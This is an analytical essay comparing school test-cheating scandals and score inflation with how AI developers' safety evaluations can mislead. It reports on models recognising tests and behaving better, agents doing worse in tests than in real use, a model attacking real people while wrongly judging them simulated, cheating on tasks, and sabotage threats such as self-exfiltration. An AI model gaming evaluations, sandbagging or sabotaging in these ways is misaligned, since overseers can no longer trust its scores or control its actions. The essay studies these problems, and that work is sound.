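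The governor rejected the district's own inquiry and in August 2010 appointed special investigators. They had answer sheets scanned again, counted erasures by hand, and conducted more than 2,100 interviews. Their report, *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011), found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. It named 178 educators, 82 of whom had confessed. The 178 include principals whom the investigators blamed for poor supervision, so fewer than 178 changed answers themselves. *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (Georgia Governor's Office, 2011) attributed the cheating mainly to pressure to meet targets.

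The erasure counts at the worst schools were far too high to be explained by chance, and investigators used them to decide where to start. But the counts couldn't show who had changed the answers, so the investigators needed testimony. At Parks, a teacher admitted opening the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copying them and melting the plastic shut again with a lighter. The school's testing coordinator wouldn't have allowed any of this, so the principal once took him out to a "retirement lunch" while teachers changed answers. With only the erasure counts to go on, investigators might have considered the coordinator the obvious suspect.

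The investigators often couldn't establish cheating when nobody confessed. At Carson, Cascade and Adamsville, between 27% and 30% of classes were flagged, but after interviewing 46 people at the three schools, the investigators concluded that the evidence didn't justify further action. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Comprehensive audit report* (2009) had already judged the erasure evidence from a 2008 summer retest at Adamsville too slight to pursue. At Jackson Elementary, by contrast, only 3.7% of classes were flagged, too few to put the school on the list, but two teachers admitted that their tone of voice might have given away answers. The investigators counted this as cheating, though both teachers called it accidental.

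Prosecutors eventually indicted 35 educators. Twenty-one pleaded guilty, and a single jury convicted 11 of the 12 who went to trial.

Erasure counts were much lower the next year, after heavy publicity and with state monitors in some schools. GPB's *Georgia Finds Fewer Erased Answers On School Tests* (2011) reported that the share of schools of moderate or severe concern fell from 10% to under 4%. At Parks, the share of flagged classes fell from 89.5% to 4%, yet the investigators concluded that staff there had cheated in 2010 too.

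### Manipulation that leaves no trace

Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating rarely flags good teaching as cheating, but it misses most moderate cheating. They tested it by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the cheating only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60% of cases, and only 34% if they scattered the corrections instead of making them in a block. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by as much as the six-answer cheating did, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

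Help during the exam is even harder to detect. Teachers in Atlanta pointed at answers, and pupils at one school said their teacher coughed a set number of times to indicate the right one. A hint leads to an erasure only if the pupil has already written a different answer, and extra time leaves no mark.

Both methods also depend on comparing classes with each other, so no class would have stood out if every teacher in Georgia had allowed an extra five minutes.

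Neither method can detect an honest error of judgement, such as England's teachers grading too generously in 2021. If a developer's staff interpreted mixed biology results too favourably, an auditor who searched their files for altered scores would find none.

### Too few results to count

Suppose an unbiased developer's results near a threshold are equally likely to fall on either side. The probability of six out of six falling on the favourable side would then be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, which is suspicious. With only three results, the probability would be 1 in 8, so a developer could rig all three without the pattern looking suspicious.

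Detection is harder when an auditor looks at several companies. If eight honest developers have three results each, the chance that at least one of them gets three favourable results out of three is about two in three. Milder bias is also harder to detect. A developer that biases its results enough to get a favourable one 70% of the time will get six out of six only about 12% of the time. An auditor would need nearly 40 results to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

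Even the assumption of equal odds is doubtful, because an auditor has no equivalent of New York's curve to show how a developer's honest results would be distributed. Models improve with each release, so honest results may all fall below a danger threshold for years and then all fall above it. Several tests of one model aren't independent either, because a single decision, such as a short time limit, can push all the results in the same direction.

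Georgia had a small version of this problem. Crim Open Campus High School had one eighth-grade class, which took three tests. One of the three was flagged, which gave the school a rate of 33% and put it in the "severe" group. The investigators sensibly didn't interview anyone there.

### Looking harder at each result

An auditor with only a few results has to learn more from each one. The closest equivalent to Georgia's answer sheets is a full set of transcripts, along with the model's instructions, tools and time limits, the original scores, and any later changes to them. Three favourable results prove little, but a single transcript could show that the scorer recorded a refusal as a lack of ability, or that the model ran out of time just before finishing. The auditor can check this only if the developer keeps the transcripts and lets someone else read them.

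Re-running the test corresponds to Chicago's retest and should be easier in one way, because a fixed version of a model doesn't lose knowledge between tests. But the outsider has to know how the original test was run. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, examined the documentation of a model available through Google's Gemini service and couldn't determine which metric or prompting method was used for its published benchmark scores. Google's announcement also mentioned an internal safety review without giving its findings or the tests used. Nearly all the technical evaluators interviewed for *Evaluation Cards* (2026) raised concerns about whether others could reproduce a score. The format proposed in that paper marks missing information and shows whether the developer or an independent party reported each result.

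A different score on a re-run doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest developer and an honest outsider could get very different scores if their set-ups differed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models' safety scores under different set-ups. One of them, map-reduce, splits a task into parts and combines the results. Under map-reduce, the share of safe responses on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was 1 to 38 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

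An evaluator could address this by using a comparison group, as Chicago did with its comparison classes. It would re-run the tests that decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards, along with similar tests from the same release whose results had no consequences. If a different set-up caused the change in scores, both groups should shift. If only the first group came out worse for the developer, the set-up would be a much less convincing explanation.

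Outsiders often can't detect manipulated scores on their own. To repeat a capability test properly, they may need the unreleased "helpful-only" version of the model that the developer used, and developers don't always promise to help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's policy 10% for third-party replication because the policy said only that the company might bring in outside evaluators if it needed their expertise.

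Re-running a test also can't reveal whether a developer chose its favourite from several genuine results. Suppose staff try five reasonable set-ups, each with an independent, even chance of giving the answer they want. The chance that at least one does is 31 in 32. They can publish only that result, and anyone who repeats the test exactly may well get the same score. To detect this, an auditor needs a list of every test the staff attempted, including abandoned ones, and a way to check that the list is complete, such as the developer's computing logs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* proposes that published scores include a record of whether the testers registered their plan in advance, whether the assessors were blinded, and whether anyone checked how the result changed under other defensible methods of analysis.

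Someone who can read both the private and public versions of a developer's report can also check whether the omissions all favour the developer. The Atlanta investigators made a similar comparison. They found that district leaders knew of an earlier inquiry that had concluded there was cheating on a 2006 writing test at Parks. The leaders took no action against the principal and kept praising the school's gains in public. A reader of the public results could not have known about the inquiry.

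Private files have gaps too, since they contain only what people chose to write down. The first person to report cheating to the Atlanta investigators had told his superiors about it months earlier. The district quickly cleared the people he accused and reprimanded him.

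## Can scores rise without anyone cheating and without the model becoming safer?

Investigators in Chicago and Atlanta were looking for falsified scores. But a score can also mislead when the pupil wrote all the answers and the marker scored them correctly. Daniel Koretz, an American researcher who has studied this problem since the 1980s, calls it score inflation, meaning that scores rise by more than the knowledge they are meant to measure.

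### How coaching inflates a score

A maths exam might have 40 questions, sampled from a much larger body of maths called the domain. People use the score to estimate how much of the domain a pupil knows. The estimate is only good if the pupil knows the tested parts about as well as the rest.

Suppose the domain has ten topics, and the exam covers the same four every year. A class knows half of each topic, so it scores 50%. Its teacher then spends most of the year on the four tested topics. The class now knows 90% of those but only 40% of the other six, which it had less time for. Its score has risen by 40 points, to 90%, while its knowledge of the whole domain has risen by only 10:

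(4 × 90 + 6 × 40) / 10 = 60

The inflation is the difference between the two gains, or 30 points. The pupils did learn something, and nobody broke a rule.

Researchers measure score inflation in a real school system with an audit test, which covers the same domain as the original test but which teachers haven't prepared their pupils for. If pupils have learned more of the domain, their scores should rise on both tests.

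### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor American city district. Until 1986 the district used one commercial multiple-choice test, and from 1987 it used another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. These are the maths results for the median school, in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is a month of schooling and 3.7 was the national average:

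| Year | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.25 | |
| 1987 | | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 3.83 | 4.3 |

Scores dropped when the district changed tests, partly because the new test's publisher had set a harder national standard. Three years later, scores had returned to their earlier level, so the schools appeared to have recovered in the published results. But scores on the old test had fallen by about four months. The schools seem to have got better at whichever test the district was using.

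About 750 pupils took both the district's current test and the old one in 1990. In maths, the median pupil scored at the 67th percentile nationally on the current test and at the 51st on the old one, after an adjustment for the different standards.

Pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave 136 other pupils a parallel form of the current maths test, which had the same kinds of questions but different items, and which also didn't count. The median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both forms, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap. The result is also evidence against tampering, although the researchers didn't design the check for that. If teachers had been correcting answer sheets, scores should have fallen on the parallel form, as they did in Chicago's retest.

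The reading results are less convincing. Reading scores also fell when the district changed tests, but they never recovered, and pupils who took both tests in 1990 did about equally well on each.

Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, calls the evidence for this kind of inflation thin and points out that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. (Lake Wobegon is a fictional town where all the children are above average, and nearly all American states once reported the same of their own children.) Phelps also objects to researchers who blame teaching to the test and rule out cheating by educators. The study's anonymity is a weakness, since nobody else can repeat the work. But Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to get districts to take part, and one still withdrew for fear of the political consequences.

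### The "Texas miracle"

Texas is easier to check because the state and both tests are public. In the 1990s its pupils made such large gains on the state exam that people called them a miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared those gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools.

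Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on NAEP, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the state exam. A gain of 0.15 would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, while 0.49 would take the same pupil to about the 69th. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state exam but grew slightly on NAEP.

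Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade maths, Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national rise, though its gain on the state exam was larger still. Another team at the same research organisation, RAND, had praised the state's NAEP results that year, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the two reports seemed to contradict each other just before a presidential election. They disagreed about how much Texas pupils had improved compared with the rest of the country, which doesn't explain why scores rose so much more on the state exam than on NAEP.

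Klein and colleagues thought the most likely cause was narrow preparation, though they didn't establish this. The state released its questions after each exam, and the next year's looked much the same. Teachers also gave the exam to their own pupils, so some teachers may have helped them. The state exam and NAEP also cover somewhat different material. Pupils may try less hard on NAEP, but that should have lowered its scores by about the same amount every year, without affecting the gains.

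The state, not the schools, scored the Texas exam, and the questions were mostly multiple-choice, so scorers had no room to be generous. New York got rid of its spike at 65 by sending papers to other schools for scoring, but that would have done nothing in Texas. If a pupil has practised one type of question all year and gets it right, every honest scorer will mark it right. The mistake comes afterwards, when someone treats the mark as a measure of the pupil's maths in general.

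### Training a model towards a safety test

A developer can teach a model to the test, as the Texas schools probably did with their pupils. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem with one of its own tests. The test puts a model in fictional situations where it can pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers used older models, trained on text written before Anthropic published the scenario, so that the models couldn't have read about it.

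They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
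| Advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two versions appear equally safe on this test. But in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, training on dilemmas like those in the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour. The version trained to give advice did best on the audits, even though its training examples were far fewer and much less like the test.

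Anthropic had also used the similar dilemmas to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Anthropic's next few models did. An outside evaluator who ran only the blackmail test would have got the same excellent result as Anthropic, and could not have told from the score how Anthropic had trained the model. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

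This research comes from one company, Anthropic, which studied its own older models using audits it built. It is still good evidence, since Anthropic was reporting a failure of its own method. The researchers also think that training directly on a test's cases can be sensible when the problem is narrow, such as a particular trick for getting past a safeguard. If the test covers nearly the whole domain, training on it leaves little of the problem unaddressed.

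A school system can't teach the same child twice by different methods and compare the results, but Anthropic could train several copies of one model in different ways and see which kind of training carried over to the audits. Developers are therefore in a good position to measure their own score inflation, if they choose to.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can get a flattering score without training towards the test if it tests many versions of a model and publishes the best result. Every score depends partly on luck, and the highest of several probably reflects more good luck than the rest.

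Suppose N versions are equally good, and the luck in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score will be too high by

σ × e(N)

where e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. If σ is 10 points, the overstatement grows like this:

| Versions tested | e(N) | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
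| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. Visitors to the leaderboard vote between answers from two anonymous models. A few large developers could test many versions there without publishing the scores of those they dropped. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had competing models on the leaderboard.

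LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, denied that it was unfair and said any developer was welcome to submit more models. It also said that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. But it accepted a recommendation about how often each model comes up for a vote, and said it would design a new way to choose which models to show voters.

The table gives the worst case, because real versions differ in quality and part of the top scorer's lead is real. If quality varies as much as luck does, only half of the expected lead is luck, and the top scorer of 27 versions is about 14 points too high instead of 20.

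The same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5% of situations, and tests each version on 200 scenarios. On average, the version with the best score will appear to misbehave in only 2.8%. For all the developer knows, that version is the safest, so releasing it is reasonable, but publishing the 2.8% is a mistake. The developer could correct the figure by testing the chosen version again on new scenarios, because luck in the second score couldn't have affected which version was chosen.

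### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness can also inflate a score, if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. This matters most for tests of behaviour, which are meant to show what the model will do in ordinary use.

It has become very common for models to suspect that they are being evaluated. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

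The 96% figure, which comes from one test of one model, shows that an evaluator can't assume the model mistakes a test for real work. It doesn't show that the model concluded it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. It would also help to know how often the model wonders whether it is being tested during ordinary use. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, 96% in a test would be weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

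Research at OpenAI suggests that a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always raise its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared six models' decisions in tests with their decisions in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, raising its score if the stated objective was right and lowering it if not. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly had some of the largest gaps between tests and real use. Presumably a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence will continue despite the warning.

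*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a stronger effect in a small experiment on a newer model. The experiment used a task that tempts a model to take a dishonest shortcut, and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covers one task and took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's better than it first appears, because the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it is a test.

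Evaluators need an estimate of how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its score, and they often don't have one. In its own audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this awareness with tools that examine a model's internal workings. It judged that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company published little or nothing about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. The complaint seems fair, because a reader who knows that 43% of the transcripts are affected, but not in which direction, can't adjust the result.

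During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. A model that wrongly convinces itself of this in a test might do the same elsewhere. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may be the reason for it.

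### What a different scorer could fix

Some of these failures would disappear if someone honest and disinterested did the scoring, and others would survive untouched:

| What went wrong | Would an honest outside scorer fix it? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer raised results that just missed a threshold | Yes | Scoring the same answers again |
| The scorer settled every doubt in the examinee's favour | Largely | Scoring the same answers again, independently |
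| The developer trained the model towards the test | No | A different test of the same domain |
| The developer published the best of many results | Only with access to all the results | A fresh test of the chosen version |
| The model recognised the test | No | A comparison with behaviour in real use |

The first two are failures of the scorer. If the model is trained towards the test or recognises it, the test fails, because it no longer represents the behaviour people care about. Selecting the best result is a failure of reporting, which a scorer can prevent only with some say over what the developer publishes.

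When a developer and an outside evaluator run the same test and agree, that is good evidence that nobody altered the score, but hardly any evidence against inflation, because both would get the same inflated result. An outsider adds more by bringing a test that the developer didn't train towards, though that advantage may not last. One school district's new maths test worked as an audit of its pupils in 1987, when nobody had prepared for it. By 1990 schools had had three years to get used to it, and researchers had to bring back the old test to find out what the pupils knew.

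## Do developers' own safety scores lean their way?

When New York State's experts re-scored a sample of Regents papers from June 2005, they lowered the marks on 80% of them. The closest equivalent for AI developers is a handful of reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and assesses their risks. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of reports in which Anthropic judged how dangerous its own models were.

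METR read Anthropic's argument, usually along with some private evidence, but mostly didn't rerun the company's tests. It considered separately whether the reasoning was sound and whether the conclusion was right.

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | Did METR agree with the rating? | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Yes | Mostly sound, overconfident in places |
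| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Yes | Several weak steps |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Yes, on other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Yes | Doubts about the method |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Yes | Models may already have crossed a warning threshold |

METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating every time. It objected to how Anthropic reached those ratings, and its most serious objections concerned automated research, meaning AI doing the work of human researchers.

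### Sabotage and misalignment

Sabotage here means harm that a model does on its own initiative, such as planting a flaw in its successor's code or copying itself out of the company's control. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR rated 16 of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4 and 4.1. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR worried that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing the goal down in the reasoning that Anthropic's staff could read, but thought this unlikely in Opus 4.

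Several of METR's smaller complaints were also about arguments from Anthropic that made the model look safer than the evidence allowed. Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR thought the two had little to do with each other. Anthropic had also argued that training for reliability would make it hard for the model to underperform on purpose, but it hadn't described the training.

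When a report argues for low risk, its weak arguments will usually err on the reassuring side, whoever wrote it, so errors in that direction aren't much evidence of bias.

The published reviews also understate how many problems Anthropic's first drafts had. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some in the meantime. Measuring a developer's leniency from the final version would therefore miss problems that the reviewer had already helped to correct.

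METR was a little less comfortable with the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It found minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed, and worried that evaluation awareness had weakened that assessment. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but some of its confidence came from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic can't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion more than the judgement Anthropic made at the time.

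By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result by saying that they doubted the method but agreed the risk was low.

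### The missing survey answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR reviewed this section of the report in May and concluded that the evidence was inadequate.

The survey was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR disliked the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Negative answers presumably counted towards low risk, so the mistake favoured the company.

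The miscount probably mattered less than the size of the sample. Suppose Anthropic had picked 20 employees at random to ask whether a model could do a researcher's job, and 19 said no while one left the question blank. If a share p of all staff would have said yes, the chance of getting n noes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we treat a chance below 5% as too small to be plausible, p could be as high as 14.6% with 19 noes, or 13.9% if the blank counts as a no. Either way, up to about one employee in seven might disagree with the apparent consensus.

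METR also objected that Anthropic had looked mainly for full automation. AI might greatly speed up research while people still do much of the work, and that could be dangerous too.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them.

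Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR published a second review that took the expected changes into account, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. It recommended reading the original review, because that one covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

Leniency can still matter even if Anthropic was right. When the true risk is far below a threshold, a lenient judge and a strict one will reach the same verdict, just as a teacher who adds three marks to every paper still gives the right result to a pupil who earned 90. Leniency changes the outcome only in borderline cases, and Anthropic had a borderline case by August.

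### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
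2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR calls this an early-warning threshold. A company that crosses it isn't necessarily in danger, but its next models may arrive sooner than anyone has planned for. Anthropic judged its own result against this threshold, which it had revised since its February report.

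In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

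Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading because the uncertainty was much larger than the gap. Suppose the error in the estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would be quite precise for a quantity like this. With a best estimate of 1.97, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is 46%. If Anthropic was right that the estimate was too high, and it should have been 1.8, the chance is still 25%. Few people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would have guessed that the chance was anywhere near that high.

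METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, the report's cut-off date. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. This is a weaker claim than saying Anthropic was wrong, and it is very close to what Anthropic had written in private.

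New York's teachers changed marks, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic did. A closer comparison would be a school that tells parents their child has passed, although the marker noted that the paper might well be a fail.

### METR's own estimate

METR published a separate study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

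The part that remains public uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader's reworking of METR's chart, gives the newer trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before that October.

The estimates look more precise than they are:

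| Estimate of the acceleration | Figure |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| Confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 |
| Figures that wouldn't have surprised the team | 1.3 or 3 |
| dprkay's alternative, with a one-off jump as well | 1.63 |

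The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed difficulty of the tasks. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. dprkay thinks there may have been a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration. METR had evidence against a jump being the whole explanation.

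The 1.9 estimate also can't show that Anthropic was wrong in August, because METR's data run to October and include newer internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

Even if everyone accepted the same number, they could still disagree about the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy sets a stricter baseline, the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was faster than the rate in METR's baseline period, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's.

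People could also disagree about AI's share of the increase. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. If progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. A lenient reader could say that AI's contribution fell short of 2, while a strict one could say that progress had doubled and AI was plausibly the main reason. The wording Cotra gives seems to favour the strict reading. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

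Some of the larger figures in this debate measure productivity rather than safety. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) argued that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagreed with him. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times.

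Cotra explains how such large gains for individuals can produce a much smaller gain for the company. A model's capabilities depend on both the computing power used in training and better methods. To double the overall pace of progress without adding computing power any faster, researchers might have to improve their methods two to three times as fast. But finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' output, so their output would have to rise by a factor of four to nine.

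By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' output speeds up discovery by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, and overall progress by less. Kwa's July claim about researchers and Anthropic's August claim about overall progress could therefore both have been right, as long as the true gain in output wasn't far above twofold.

### Bias, uncertainty or error

The missing survey answer looks like an ordinary mistake, because it concerned one response and the evaluators could find it in the data. Anthropic's public sentence about the factor of 2 also erred on the reassuring side. But if errors were equally likely to fall either way, both would favour the company a quarter of the time.

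Honest uncertainty explains most of the dispute about the number. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and outsiders didn't foresee it any sooner. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If people with nothing to gain from a low number guessed lower than Anthropic did, a low estimate is poor evidence of motivated reasoning.

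Anthropic had written in private that the true figure might be above 2, so uncertainty doesn't explain why it told the public less about its doubts. Staff may have shortened the passage, or removed it along with confidential figures, though it's hard to see how the words "it seems plausible" would help a competitor. Although it rests on one sentence, this is the best evidence in any of the five reviews that a developer's judgement leaned in its own favour.

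Deliberate concealment seems unlikely, since Anthropic gave the private version to its reviewers. Mild leniency is a better explanation. Someone who believes the answer is a bit below 2 will sincerely find "not yet by a factor of 2" a fair summary, much as a New York teacher might find one more point in an essay that scored 64.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* gives a similar example from outside the risk reports. It lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking uninvolved people were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

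But Anthropic has also marked itself down. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in August that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. It then downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. A company that always shaded its conclusions in its own favour would probably not have done this, although Anthropic may have feared that someone else would reveal the gap first.

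It isn't clear which answer about acceleration suits Anthropic best. A safety team may prefer to stay below a threshold, but the company also competes on how fast its models improve. Cotra notes that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors could take that as a warning or as an attraction. A company that sells shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, which may have made the wording more candid than in August.

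### Checks on the other developers

OpenAI has had outside checks too, though mostly of different kinds. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes tests of GPT-5 before its release. METR used AI to read through the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, but also turned up many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also filled in a checklist of assurances about matters that METR couldn't see for itself, and its answers made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. On those matters, METR relied on OpenAI's word instead of checking it.

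METR's work on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with downloadable weights, is closer to the Anthropic reviews. An October 2025 entry in METR's list of publications covers its recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of these models, and what OpenAI did in response. METR was checking OpenAI's method. If its recommendations changed the experiments, they may have improved OpenAI's conclusion, but we can't tell from them which way that conclusion would have leaned without METR's help.

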